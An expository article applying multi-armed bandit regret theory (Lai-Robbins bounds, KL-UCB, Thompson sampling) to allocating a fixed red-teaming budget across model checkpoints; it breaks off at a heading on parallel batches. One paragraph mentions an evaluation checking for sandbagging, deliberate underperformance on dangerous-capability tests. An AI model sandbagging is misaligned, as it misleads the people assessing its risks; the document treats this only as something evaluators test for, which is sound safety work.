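# Logarithmic regret lower bounds for dividing a fixed red-teaming budget among model checkpoints

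## What is being divided, and what does regret measure?

A large language model changes throughout its training, and its developer saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Before a release, staff and outside specialists red-team the model, which means they try to make it behave unsafely. These tests take money and time, so a developer with several checkpoints and a fixed budget has to decide how many tests each checkpoint gets, and can revise the decision as results come in.

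Statisticians have studied decisions of this form since the 1930s and call them multi-armed bandit problems, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown odds and must choose which one to play with each coin. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved the theory's best-known limit in 1985. It concerns regret, which in red-teaming is the expected number of failures a tester misses by not knowing from the start which checkpoint fails most often. For any testing rule that performs acceptably whatever the true failure rates are, regret grows at least with the logarithm of the budget. How much that matters in practice depends on what counts as a test, how much of the budget it uses and what the tester hopes to get from it.

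### Several checkpoints, one budget

Laboratories test more than the version they release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document that accompanied those models in September, describes how the company usually evaluates several snapshots during training, then judges risk from both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Anthropic described the same procedure for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It opened an early version of that model to widespread internal use on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review, so an unsafe checkpoint could have done damage inside the company well before any release.

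Different checkpoints may also get different tests. For Mythos 5.1, biology and chemistry red-teamers generally worked with an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which lacked the usual harmlessness safeguards, because refusals would have hidden some of the model's capabilities. Anthropic ran its automated tests for novel weapons on the final version. Outside evaluators also see intermediate versions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses AI models, examined an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. For Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and compared the results with those of an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

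Evaluators sometimes literally divide their samples among checkpoints. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of a check for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities). The company drew 1,000 transcripts from a mixture of two partially trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only version. The budget can also be time rather than money. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days.

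In the theory, a test is a single attempt on a single checkpoint. The tester sends one prompt or sets one task, then records a 1 if the model's behaviour was unsafe and a 0 if it was not. The failure rate of checkpoint i, written p_i, is the probability of a 1. Some published safety results already have this form. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the outputs of its model GPT-5.4 Thinking would not violate its harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,150 outputs. That estimate is for ordinary conversations, and prompts that a red-teamer has picked to cause trouble should produce violations more often. Other results fit less well. Anthropic's experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, so a tester would have to choose a score above which the result counts as a failure.

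### Why one test costs more than another

Write c_i for the price of one test on checkpoint i. Most public price figures come from capability benchmarks, in which a model works as an agent on tasks with a checkable outcome, but an agentic safety test runs up its bill in the same way. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. That is a little under two dollars a run, and the average conceals a great deal. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, list what a full pass costs when three models attempt the same tasks through the same agent software. Dividing by the number of tasks gives a price per test:

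| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 500 | $1.43 | $1.52 | $1.87 |
| GAIA (questions that need several tools) | 165 | $7.91 | $0.74 | $1.80 |
| Commit0 (writing software libraries) | 54 | $12.48 | $5.56 | $1.19 |

Claude 5 is the cheapest of the three to test on the first benchmark but costs more than ten times as much as GPT-5.5 on the second. The price depends on both the model and the test, so a tester cannot assume that a price from one kind of test applies to another. Much of the spread comes from the number of steps an agent takes, because each time it reads a file, runs a command or retries after a failure, it makes at least one more call to the model. The surrounding software also affects the cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, cites a comparison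 of agent configurations in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold.

These differences are between models from different companies, whereas checkpoints from one training run normally have the same size and therefore the same price per token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). One checkpoint can still cost more to test than another, because it may reason for longer before it answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the output costs 20 cents for a test in which the model writes 5,000 tokens and 40 cents for one in which it writes 10,000. A developer pays its own computing costs instead of the list price, but the second test still costs roughly twice as much as the first. If the candidates come from training runs of different sizes, the larger model usually costs more per token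 as well.

Human time is harder to price and can cost more than all of this. In one exercise with Mythos 5.1, five PhD biologists were paired with about five language-model specialists, and the teams had 16 hours for a single problem.

The cost of testing grows with the number of checkpoints. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight benchmarks at roughly $800, so testing ten checkpoints at that price would cost about $8,000 without repeats. The research group EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 small models in its Pythia collection, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* quotes a warning that evaluating those checkpoints may cost more than the original training.

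### The bandit model and its assumptions

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) sets out the standard model, in which each of K arms has its own unknown probability distribution of rewards. In every round the player chooses one arm and sees only a reward drawn from that arm's distribution, independently of earlier rounds. Here each checkpoint is an arm, one test is one play, and an unsafe result is a reward of 1, since the tester is looking for failures. A policy is a rule that picks the next checkpoint to test from the results so far.

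Every policy involves a tradeoff between testing the checkpoint that looks best so far, which finds failures now, and testing the others, which may show that one of them is better.

The model describes red-teaming only if the failure rates stay fixed. A checkpoint is a frozen copy, but its failure rate also depends on how the tester chooses prompts. The rate is constant if an automated system draws prompts at random from one large pool, but it climbs if a human red-teamer gets better during the week. The results also may not be independent, because testers who find a failure often try small variations on it and find a cluster of related failures.

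The model also treats prices as known. For agents, only the average price can be known, because two runs of the same task may differ in length. Testers can also lower the price of a safety evaluation by stopping runs early, though some results would then be wrong. Shi and colleagues trained classifiers that stop a run once its outcome seems clear. On three benchmarks, this saved between 13% and 26% of the agents' steps, and 89% to 97% of the predicted outcomes were correct.

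Another assumption is that every failure is worth the same, so a tenth example of a familiar weakness counts as much as the first sign of a new one. This is the least realistic of the assumptions, but it is the one that lets a tester add up failures.

The basic model treats the arms as unrelated, so results on one checkpoint carry no information about the next, even though the two may share nearly all their training. Anthropic assumed the opposite when it red-teamed an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1 and described it as representative of the final model.

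Although red-teaming consists of adversarial tests, the bandit model used here is what mathematicians call stochastic, meaning that the failure rates are fixed and must be estimated. In an adversarial bandit, an opponent sets the rewards, possibly in response to the player's earlier choices.

### Three checkpoints

In a made-up example, a developer has three checkpoints, A, B and C, and a budget of 10,000 units of money. A test on B costs twice as much as a test on A or C, perhaps because B reasons for twice as long.

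| Checkpoint | Failure rate p | Cost per test c | Yield p/c | Expected failures if it gets the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 1 | 0.004 | 40 |
| B | 0.006 | 2 | 0.003 | 30 |
| C | 0.002 | 1 | 0.002 | 20 |

B fails most often, six times in a thousand tests, compared with four for A. But a thousand tests on B cost 2,000 units, and the same money buys 2,000 tests on A, which find eight failures on average. For a tester with limited funds, the quantity that matters is the yield, p_i divided by c_i, which is the expected number of failures per unit of money. We write r* for the highest yield, which is A's, at 0.004.

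Whether A is also the right checkpoint to concentrate on depends on the tester's purpose. If the tester wants as many failures as possible, so that engineers can study the transcripts and use them in further training, the best arm is A, which has the highest yield. If the tester has to decide which checkpoint to release, the best arm is C, which has the lowest failure rate, and the failures found along the way matter only as evidence.

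The two purposes require different divisions of the budget. Someone who collects failures efficiently will soon use almost all of it on A and learn little about C, the checkpoint that ought to be released. Cumulative regret, the quantity in Lai and Robbins's theorem, measures success at collecting failures, and from here on "regret" alone means cumulative regret. The measure for choosing a checkpoint is simple regret, which depends only on how good the final choice is. Anthropic says it uses its snapshots to judge a release candidate and the trend behind it, which is closer to choosing a checkpoint than to collecting failures, though it is not quite either.

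### Regret as a count of misplaced tests

Regret is the expected number of failures found by a tester who knows all the failure rates, minus the expected number found by the policy.

Take the simple case first, where every test costs 1 and the budget pays for n tests. Let p* be the highest failure rate, and let n_i be the expected number of tests that the policy spends on checkpoint i. The informed tester puts every test on the best checkpoint and expects n × p* failures. The policy can expect the sum of p_i × n_i. Since the n_i add up to n, one can also write n × p* as the sum of p* × n_i, and subtracting term by term gives the identity that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use throughout their analysis:

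regret = sum over all checkpoints of (p* − p_i) × n_i

The difference in brackets is the gap of checkpoint i, the expected loss from one test spent there and not on the best checkpoint.

Prices change the gap but leave the argument intact. The informed tester now spends the whole budget at the highest yield and expects r* × budget failures. If the policy also spends everything (leaving aside a remainder too small to buy a test), the budget equals the sum of c_i × n_i. The same subtraction then gives

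regret = sum over all checkpoints of (r* × c_i − p_i) × n_i

Here the gap is the number of failures that spending the price of the test on the best checkpoint would be expected to find, minus the number the test itself is expected to find. It is zero for A, 0.004 × 2 − 0.006 = 0.002 for B, and 0.004 × 1 − 0.002 = 0.002 for C. A single test on B therefore loses as much as a single test on C, because B fails relatively often but is too expensive to test, while C is cheap to test but seldom fails.

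A developer who gives each checkpoint the same number of tests can run 2,500 on each, which uses 2,500 of the budget on A, 5,000 on B and 2,500 on C. The expected number of failures found is 10 on A, 15 on B and 5 on C, or 30 in all. The informed tester would expect to find 40, so the regret is 10. The formula gives the same result, with 0.002 × 2,500 = 5 for B and the same for C.

The identity matters because a policy cannot change the gaps between checkpoints, only how often it tests each one. To prove that regret must be large, it is therefore enough to prove that any sensible policy must test the wrong checkpoints many times. The word "sensible" is needed because a developer who tested only A, out of habit, would have zero regret in this example but very high regret if A never failed. The theory excludes such lucky guesses by considering only uniformly fast policies, whose regret grows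 slowly whatever the true rates are.

Regret in this sense is an expectation, and actual results will vary around it. Someone who uses all 10,000 units on A expects 40 failures, with a standard deviation of about 6, so a count of 34 or 46 would be unsurprising. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this measure pseudo-regret, to distinguish it from a harsher one that compares the player with whichever arm did best in the actual results. Luck alone can raise the harsher measure to the order of the square root of the number of tests, which would hide the logarithmic effect that the theory describes.

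### How much one test reveals

How many tests on the wrong checkpoints are unavoidable depends on how quickly results can distinguish one failure rate from another. Suppose the tester wants to know whether C's failure rate is 0.002 or as high as A's, 0.004. Unsafe results are rare under either rate, but they are half as likely under 0.002 as under 0.004, so each one halves the odds in favour of 0.002. A safe result has probability 0.998 under the first rate and 0.996 under the second, so it multiplies those odds by only about 1.002.

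Statisticians take natural logarithms so that they can add such factors instead of multiplying them. The natural logarithm of x, written ln x, is the power to which e (about 2.718) is raised to get x. It grows very slowly. A tenfold increase in the budget adds only ln 10, or about 2.3, to its logarithm, so ln 10,000 is about 9.2 and ln 100,000 is about 11.5.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, kl(p, q), is the average evidence per test against the rate q when the true rate is p. For yes-or-no results the formula is

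kl(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The first term covers unsafe results and the second covers safe ones, each weighted by how often that result occurs. With p = 0.002 and q = 0.004, the first term is 0.002 × ln 0.5, or about −0.001386. The second is 0.998 × ln(0.998/0.996), or about 0.002002. The sum is about 0.000616.

The divergence is zero when the two rates are equal and positive otherwise. The order of the rates matters. For example, kl(0.002, 0.004) is about 0.000616, while kl(0.004, 0.002) is about 0.000775. The first value applies to the developer's tests on C. Ten-to-one evidence corresponds to a total of ln 10, or about 2.3, which takes about 3,740 tests on average at 0.000616 per test. Those tests would use more than a third of the budget on the checkpoint with the lowest yield of the three.

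## Why must every reliable policy lose at least a logarithmic amount?

Ten-to-one evidence is too weak to give up on a checkpoint for good. If C looks poor but is in fact the best checkpoint, a developer who drops it loses a little on every later test, so the damage grows with the budget. To keep the expected damage small, the chance of that mistake has to shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tests, T. On a log scale, that requires about ln T of evidence, which the developer can get only by testing C. If C really is poor, the unavoidable loss is the number of extra failures those tests would have found on the best checkpoint.

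*Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) made this argument exact for samples that all cost the same. We assume for now that every test costs 1, so the budget of 10,000 buys 10,000 tests. B is then the best checkpoint, with a failure rate of 0.006, compared with 0.004 for A and 0.002 for C.

### Excluding lucky guesses

A policy that always tests B has no regret at these rates, but if C's rate were 0.010, the same policy would lose 0.004 failures per test, and its regret would be proportional to T. Lai and Robbins exclude such policies by setting a precise limit on how fast regret may grow.

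A policy is uniformly fast if, for every possible set of failure rates and every positive power a, its regret divided by T^a tends to zero as T grows. Regret that grows like ln T or (ln T)^5 meets this condition. Regret that grows like the square root of T does not, because the ratio does not tend to zero when a = 0.5. Always testing B also fails the condition, because one unfavourable set of rates is enough to disqualify a policy. So does reserving even 1% of the tests for each checkpoint, whatever the results.

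Researchers still need such a condition. *Experimentation and Commitment under Reward Shifts* (2026) studies a bandit problem with changing rewards and uses a version of the condition to exclude "guessing policies", which can do extremely well on particular problems.

An older and weaker requirement is that the average number of failures per test should approach the best checkpoint's rate. *Herbert Robbins* (2024), a National Academy of Sciences memoir of the statistician, describes a two-arm rule he published in 1952 that meets this requirement. The player samples the arm that looks better, except at a sparse set of times fixed in advance, when the player samples the arm with fewer samples so far.

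It is hard to decide how sparse those times should be. If they fall at tests 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, there are 100 of them in the first 10,000 tests and 1,000 in the first million, so regret grows like the square root of T. If they fall at tests 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, there are only 14 in the first 10,000. With failure rates of a few per thousand, 14 tests would probably find no failures. Lai and Robbins pointed out that the right spacing depends on the failure rates, which the player does not know, so they wanted the test results to determine it.

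### The bound for yes-or-no results

As before, n_i is the expected number of tests on checkpoint i, and p* is the highest failure rate. Lai and Robbins proved that for any uniformly fast policy, and any checkpoint whose rate is below p*,

n_i / ln T ≥ 1 / kl(p_i, p*) in the limit as T grows

The numerator on the right is the evidence required, in units of ln T, and the denominator is the evidence that one test supplies on average. Each test on checkpoint i loses p* − p_i failures, so multiplying by the gaps and adding gives the bound on regret:

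regret / ln T ≥ sum over inferior checkpoints of (p* − p_i) / kl(p_i, p*) in the limit

For the three checkpoints, the figures are:

| Checkpoint | Gap | Evidence per test, kl(p_i, 0.006) | Tests per unit of ln T | Failures lost per unit of ln T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 0.00038 | 2,630 | 5.3 |
| C | 0.004 | 0.00181 | 550 | 2.2 |

The regret coefficient is the sum of the last column, about 7.5 failures per unit of ln T. A tenfold increase in the number of tests adds 2.3 to ln T, so in the long run the developer must run about 6,060 more tests on A and 1,270 more on C, and misses about 17 more failures as a result.

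Checkpoint A accounts for 70% of the loss, although each test on A adds only half as much loss as a test on C. A's failure rate is closer to B's than C's is, and small differences take many tests to detect. When rates are close, halving the gap cuts the evidence per test to about a quarter, so the tester needs about four times as many tests. Each test adds half as much loss, so the total loss roughly doubles.

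Lai and Robbins credit Reimnitz with an earlier policy that achieved logarithmic regret for two arms with yes-or-no results, though its coefficient was larger than necessary. Lai and Robbins's own policies reached the coefficient in the theorem, so no one can prove a lower bound with a higher coefficient.

### Results with more than two outcomes

The original theorem covers distributions that depend on a single unknown number, such as a failure rate. The distribution of scores from 0 to 4, such as those Anthropic's biology experts gave, depends on four unknown numbers, because the five probabilities add up to one. *Optimal Adaptive Policies for Sequential Allocation Problems* (Burnetas and Katehakis, 1996) extended the bound to such cases.

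Their version replaces kl(p_i, p*) with the smallest divergence between the checkpoint's actual distribution of results and any possible distribution whose average is higher than the best checkpoint's. The smallest divergence matters because the tester has to rule out every way the checkpoint might be the best, including the one that is hardest to detect. For yes-or-no results, a checkpoint can be better only by having a higher failure rate, so the formula reduces to Lai and Robbins's.

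With severity scores, a checkpoint could have a high average because it often does something slightly unsafe or because it very occasionally does something terrible. Moving 0.1% of the results from 0 to 4 raises the average score by 0.004. A thousand tests without a 4 would be weak evidence against a 0.1% rate of 4s, shifting the odds by a factor of about 2.7. So a developer who cares about severity may need many more tests to dismiss a checkpoint than a developer who only counts failures.

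### A proof that changes one checkpoint

In *Explore First, Exploit Next*, Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2018) gave a short proof of both results. To apply it to C, we suppose that A and B are unchanged but C's failure rate is 0.0061, just above B's. We write n_C for the expected number of tests on C at the true rates, and m_C for the expected number at the altered rates.

Consider the complete record of the T tests, which lists the checkpoint and the result of each one. A test on A or B provides no evidence about which set of rates is correct, because its results are equally likely under both. The policy's choices provide none either, since it applies the same rule to the same earlier results in both cases. Each test on C provides kl(0.002, 0.0061), or about 0.00188, on average. Therefore

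average evidence in the record = n_C × kl(0.002, 0.0061)

This is an exact equality, even though the policy decides how often to test C as it goes along.

Now suppose that someone picks one of the T tests at random and notes only whether it was a test on C. The answer is yes with probability n_C/T at the true rates and m_C/T at the altered rates. It cannot contain more evidence than the full record from which it came, a principle that information theorists call the data-processing inequality. So

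n_C × kl(0.002, 0.0061) ≥ kl(n_C/T, m_C/T)

Garivier and colleagues call the general form of this the fundamental inequality. It holds at every T and for every policy. For the policy that always tests B, n_C and m_C are both zero, so the inequality reduces to 0 ≥ 0.

At the true rates, C is inferior, so a uniformly fast policy must make n_C/T tend to zero. At the altered rates, C is the best checkpoint, so the same policy must test it almost all the time. The expected number of tests left for A and B, T − m_C, must eventually be smaller than T^a for every positive a. The policy can distinguish the two cases only by its results on C.

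To find out how much evidence this requires, Garivier and colleagues use a simple consequence of the formula for kl:

kl(x, y) ≥ (1 − x) × ln(1/(1 − y)) − ln 2

Here x is n_C/T and y is m_C/T. The share of tests that do not go to C at the altered rates is 1 − y, which is eventually below T^a/T. Its reciprocal is therefore above T^(1−a), and the logarithm of that is (1 − a) × ln T. Substituting this into the inequality gives

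n_C × kl(0.002, 0.0061) ≥ (1 − n_C/T) × (1 − a) × ln T − ln 2

When we divide both sides by ln T and let T grow, the terms n_C/T and ln 2/ln T disappear. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the right-hand side approaches 1. In the limit, n_C/ln T is at least 1/kl(0.002, 0.0061), or about 532. The rate 0.0061 was arbitrary, and lowering it towards 0.006 raises the result to the 550 in the table. The same argument applied to A gives 2,630.

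The fundamental inequality can also give a minimum number of tests at a fixed T, if we know how the policy would behave at the altered rates. Suppose that in a million tests the policy would run only 1,000 on A and B if C were the best. To recognise a good checkpoint that quickly, it must run at least about 3,650 tests on C when C's failure rate is 0.002.

Lai and Robbins's original proof compares probabilities directly. If a record contains evidence L against the altered rates, it is e^L times as likely at the true rates as at the altered ones. A policy that tests C much less than the theorem requires will almost always collect less than ln T of evidence, so testing C this little can be at most about T times as likely at the true rates as at the altered ones. At the altered rates, C is the best checkpoint, and testing it this little would add so much regret that a uniformly fast policy almost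 never does so. The probability is small enough that it still tends to zero when multiplied by a factor of this size. This argument is harder to follow, but it proves the stronger result that, once T is large, the policy must reach nearly ln T/kl(p_i, p*) tests on an inferior checkpoint in almost every run, not merely on average.

### Why actual regret can be lower

The theorem describes what happens as T grows without limit, so we can't simply insert a budget into its formula. At T = 10,000, ln T is about 9.2, and the formula gives 24,200 tests on A and 5,100 on C, almost three times the whole budget. It gives a regret of 69 failures, yet a developer who put every test on C, the worst choice, would lose only 40, and one who divided the tests equally would lose 20. The formula's number of tests on inferior checkpoints exceeds the budget until T reaches about 33,000.

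The same thing happens with good policies in simulations. Garivier and colleagues ran Thompson sampling, a well-known policy, on six arms with success rates between 0.5% and 5%. Its regret grew almost in proportion to T at first and then stayed far below the supposed lower bound, which they say it can reach only when T is extremely large.

Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, found a similar shortfall with realistic data. The arms were the ten most-rated films in a public ratings dataset, and a reward was a rating of at least four stars. After 20,000 rounds, policies that reach the bound in the limit had incurred only 53% to 81% of the regret given by the formula. Balsubramani measured how much each step of the proof contributed to this gap. The largest contribution came from the steps that replace a policy's actual behaviour with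 the assumption that it is uniformly fast and then let T go to infinity. That assumption only restricts behaviour as T goes to infinity, so a policy can satisfy it without having collected ln T of evidence by round 20,000.

Garivier and colleagues proved a version for finite T that applies to policies satisfying a stricter condition. It subtracts a correction that grows like the logarithm of ln T, which is negligible in the limit but can be large in practice. With three checkpoints, the explicit correction in their theorem cancels the whole bound until T reaches tens of trillions, even with the most favourable constant their condition allows. They chose some of the terms for convenience, so a more careful calculation could give a stronger bound. Still, the formula is more useful for comparing checkpoints, or showing how the loss depends on the gaps, than for predicting the loss from a particular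 budget.

Regret is an expectation, so a regret of 50 failures could mean losing 50 in every run, or losing 40 in 99 runs out of 100 and 1,040 in the remaining run. For one common family of policies, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that the probability of a loss proportional to T falls only as a power of T. Rare but very bad runs therefore remain possible, which matters to a developer whose single budget allows only one run.

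### When the bound disappears

The proof needs an altered set of rates that the tester cannot rule out in advance. If the developer knew that C's failure rate was at most 0.005, C could not beat B at any possible rate. The theorem would then require no tests on C, and the coefficient would fall from 7.5 to 5.3. In Burnetas and Katehakis's version, the smallest divergence is then a minimum over an empty set, which is infinite by convention, so the required number of tests per unit of ln T is zero. Lai and Robbins avoided this case by assuming that for every possible value of the unknown number, another value gives a slightly higher average.

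Knowing only the highest failure rate has an even larger effect. Suppose the developer knew that the best checkpoint fails at exactly 0.006 but not which checkpoint it is. The altered rates in the proof would be impossible, because they raise C to 0.0061. One could instead set C to 0.006 and lower B, but the policy already tests B most of the time, and those tests would reveal the change without extra tests on C. Garivier and colleagues describe a policy for this situation whose regret stays below a fixed limit however large T becomes. The logarithmic loss therefore comes from not knowing how high the failure rate could be, which is the normal situation in red-teaming.

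### The worst-case bound

The coefficient in Lai and Robbins's theorem grows without limit as two checkpoints' failure rates get closer. If A's failure rate were 0.0059, A would contribute nearly 120 failures per unit of ln T, or almost 1,100 at T = 10,000. But each test on A would lose only 0.0001 failures compared with a test on B, so 10,000 tests on A would lose only one failure. At a fixed budget, very small gaps cause little loss, and very large gaps are easy to detect. The largest losses come from intermediate gaps that are just small enough to go undetected.

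A different lower bound measures that damage. For any policy, any T and any number of arms K of at least two, there is a set of reward distributions between 0 and 1 for which

regret ≥ (1/20) × the smaller of √(K × T) and T

Garivier and colleagues derive it from the same fundamental inequality and note that 1/8 can replace 1/20. It requires no condition on the policy, because the problem is chosen to exploit the policy's weaknesses. For example, a developer who always tests B faces a problem in which B is not the best checkpoint.

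An example with three checkpoints that all fail half the time shows where the square root comes from. In 10,000 tests, at least one checkpoint gets no more than 3,333 on average. If that checkpoint's failure rate is raised to 0.5043, each test on it supplies about 0.0000375 of evidence of the change, and 3,333 tests supply 0.125, enough to shift the odds by only 13%. The policy will therefore behave much as before and spend a large share of its tests on the other two checkpoints. By Garivier and colleagues' calculation, its regret is at least 18 failures.

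With a larger budget, the hard problem needs a smaller gap. If the gap shrinks like √(K/T), the total evidence stays at 0.125 whatever T is. The loss is roughly T times the gap, so it is proportional to √(K × T). *Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes* (2026) applies the same construction to arms in several classes, repeating the search for one slightly better arm independently in each class.

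The two bounds are compatible because they treat the failure rates differently. In the Lai and Robbins bound, the rates stay constant as T grows, so a good policy eventually learns to tell the checkpoints apart. In the worst-case bound, the rates are chosen after T is fixed, and they can be closer together for every larger T. A hundredfold increase in T multiplies its square root by ten but adds only 4.6 to its logarithm.

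A developer who wanted a guarantee before seeing any results would need to consider the worst case. But the checkpoints in this proof fail about half the time, while those in the example fail at most six times in a thousand. At 10,000 tests, the worst-case bound with the constant 1/8 is about 22 failures, more than a third of the 60 the developer could expect to find by testing only B.

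## Which index policies reach the bound, and how fragile are they?

Lai and Robbins described policies that reach their bound, but Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) point out in *Thompson Sampling* that these were inefficient to run and had no guarantee for any finite number of tests. Simpler policies now reach the same coefficient for yes-or-no results, but in rare runs they all neglect the best checkpoint for most of the budget. Each test again uses one unit of the budget, so B, with a failure rate of 0.006, remains the best of the three checkpoints.

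### The highest plausible failure rate

An index policy computes one number for each checkpoint and then tests the checkpoint with the highest number. John Gittins proved in 1979 that such a policy is optimal in a Bayesian version of the problem in which later rewards count for less, but his indices are hard to compute. Cappé, Garivier and colleagues (2012), in *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation*, trace the modern approach to Lai and Robbins, and later Burnetas and Katehakis, who suggested approximating a Gittins index by the top of a confidence interval. In red-teaming, the top of the interval is the highest failure rate compatible with a checkpoint's results.

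Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, turned the suggestion into a short algorithm and proved that it reaches the bound for yes-or-no results. The name stands for Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bound. If N_i is the number of tests so far on checkpoint i, and t is the number on all checkpoints together, then

index of checkpoint i = the largest q for which N_i × kl(estimate for i, q) ≤ ln t

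The estimate is the share of tests on the checkpoint that produced a failure. The left-hand side of the inequality is the evidence from those tests against the rate q. The policy rules out a rate only when the evidence against it exceeds ln t, the same amount needed in the proof of the lower bound. As a checkpoint gets more tests, its index falls towards its estimate. Tests on the other checkpoints increase ln t, so the index of a checkpoint that isn't being tested rises slowly until the policy tests it again.

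Suppose each checkpoint has had 1,000 tests and has failed at exactly its true rate. Then t is 3,000 and ln t is about 8, so A's index is the largest q for which kl(0.004, q) is at most 0.008. At q = 0.018, the two terms of the divergence are −0.0060 and 0.0141, which sum to 0.0081, so A's index is just below 0.018. The last column of the table shows a cruder index for comparison.

| Checkpoint | Failures in 1,000 tests | KL-UCB index | Hoeffding-type index |
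|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.018 | 0.067 |
| B | 6 | 0.022 | 0.069 |
| C | 2 | 0.014 | 0.065 |

KL-UCB tests B next. If B keeps failing six tests in a thousand, KL-UCB tests it about 470 times in a row before B's index drops to A's.

Garivier and Cappé's proof needs a higher threshold, ln t + 3 × ln(ln t). At 10,000 tests, the extra term raises the threshold from 9.2 to 15.9, which leads to a lot of extra testing, and they recommend leaving it out in practice. The guarantee is also weak at this budget. Cappé and colleagues' upper bound on the expected number of tests on an inferior checkpoint adds several terms to ln T/kl(p_i, p*), and for A the largest is about 85,000 tests at T = 10,000. Like the lower bound, the guarantee describes the long run, and the evidence for smaller budgets comes from simulations.

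For severity scores, Cappé and colleagues apply the same idea to whole distributions. The index is the highest average score of any distribution that the results have not yet ruled out. The algorithm always includes the highest possible score in this calculation, even if no transcript has received it. This matters for safety tests because otherwise a checkpoint whose 1,000 transcripts all scored 0 would have an index of 0, and the policy might never test it again.

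### What a simpler index costs

The better-known policy UCB, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer analysed in 2002, relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of bounded results can stray from its expected value. In the tuned form that Garivier and Cappé study, its index is

estimate + √(ln t / (2 × N_i))

For A, after 1,000 tests, that is 0.004 + 0.063, or about 0.067. The margin for uncertainty is almost 16 times the estimate.

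UCB's regret also grows like ln T, but with a larger coefficient than necessary. For each unit of ln T, UCB can run 1/(2 × gap²) tests on an inferior checkpoint, while KL-UCB runs 1/kl(p_i, p*). If the developer were choosing only between A and C, with rates of 0.004 and 0.002, this would be 125,000 tests for UCB and about 1,620 for KL-UCB.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of results between 0 and 1, including those with the largest possible variance, 0.25. A checkpoint that fails four times in a thousand has a variance of about 0.004, so its estimated failure rate is much more accurate than the inequality implies. KL-UCB accounts for this because the divergence depends on the rates themselves, not only on the gap between them.

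Suppose, as a rough calculation, that the budget is 10,000 tests and failures arrive exactly at their true rates. KL-UCB would keep the three indices about level by running 5,700 tests on B, 2,800 on A and 1,500 on C, for a regret of about 12 failures. The Hoeffding-type index would lead to 3,700, 3,300 and 3,000 tests and a regret of about 19. Dividing the tests equally gives a regret of 20, so the Hoeffding-type index would barely improve on equal division at these failure rates.

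Cappé and colleagues simulated a problem with low success rates, though much higher than the developer's. The best of ten arms succeeded 10% of the time and the others 5%, 2% or 1%. Over 50,000 simulated runs, they found a "huge gap" between UCB and KL-UCB. UCB's coefficient in this problem is, by the formulas, a little under four times KL-UCB's, compared with 77 times for A and C. KL-UCB's average regret was still below the Lai and Robbins formula at the longest horizons they tried. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz found the same shortfall for Thompson sampling.

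Developers with graded scores can also use the yes-or-no version of KL-UCB after rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1. Garivier and Cappé proved that yes-or-no results are the most spread out of all bounded results with a given average, so the index remains valid. It may no longer be optimal, but its guarantee is better than UCB's.

### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed a different rule in 1933, which uses a random draw instead of an index. The tester starts with a probability distribution for each checkpoint's failure rate. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) uses the uniform distribution, which treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After S unsafe and F safe results from a checkpoint, Bayes's rule turns its distribution into a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1, which narrows as results accumulate. Before each test, the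 policy draws a failure rate from each checkpoint's distribution and tests the checkpoint with the highest draw.

After the 3,000 tests in the table, A's distribution is Beta(5, 997), B's is Beta(7, 995) and C's is Beta(3, 999). B has the highest draw about 69% of the time, A about 26% and C about 5%. Given the results and the uniform starting point, these are also the probabilities that each checkpoint has the highest true failure rate. As *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) explains, the policy therefore tests options where another result might help identify the best one, and avoids options that are almost certainly worse.

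Kaufmann and colleagues were the first to prove that Thompson sampling reaches Lai and Robbins's bound for yes-or-no results. The usual proof for index policies requires the best checkpoint's index to be above its true failure rate almost always, but Thompson sampling's index is a random draw that falls below the true rate about half the time. Kaufmann and colleagues instead showed that the best checkpoint is very unlikely to receive too few tests. For some power b between 0 and 1, the probability that it has received at most t^b of the first t tests shrinks so fast that the sum over all t is finite. Thompson sampling also had lower regret than KL-UCB in their simulations.

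*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a survey, also gives a worst-case guarantee that the regret of Thompson sampling grows no faster than √(K × T × ln T). This exceeds the worst-case lower bound only by a constant factor times √(ln T). The survey also describes Bayes-UCB, a compromise between the two approaches, which uses a high percentile of each Beta distribution as an index and also reaches the logarithmic bound.

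### Tests in parallel batches

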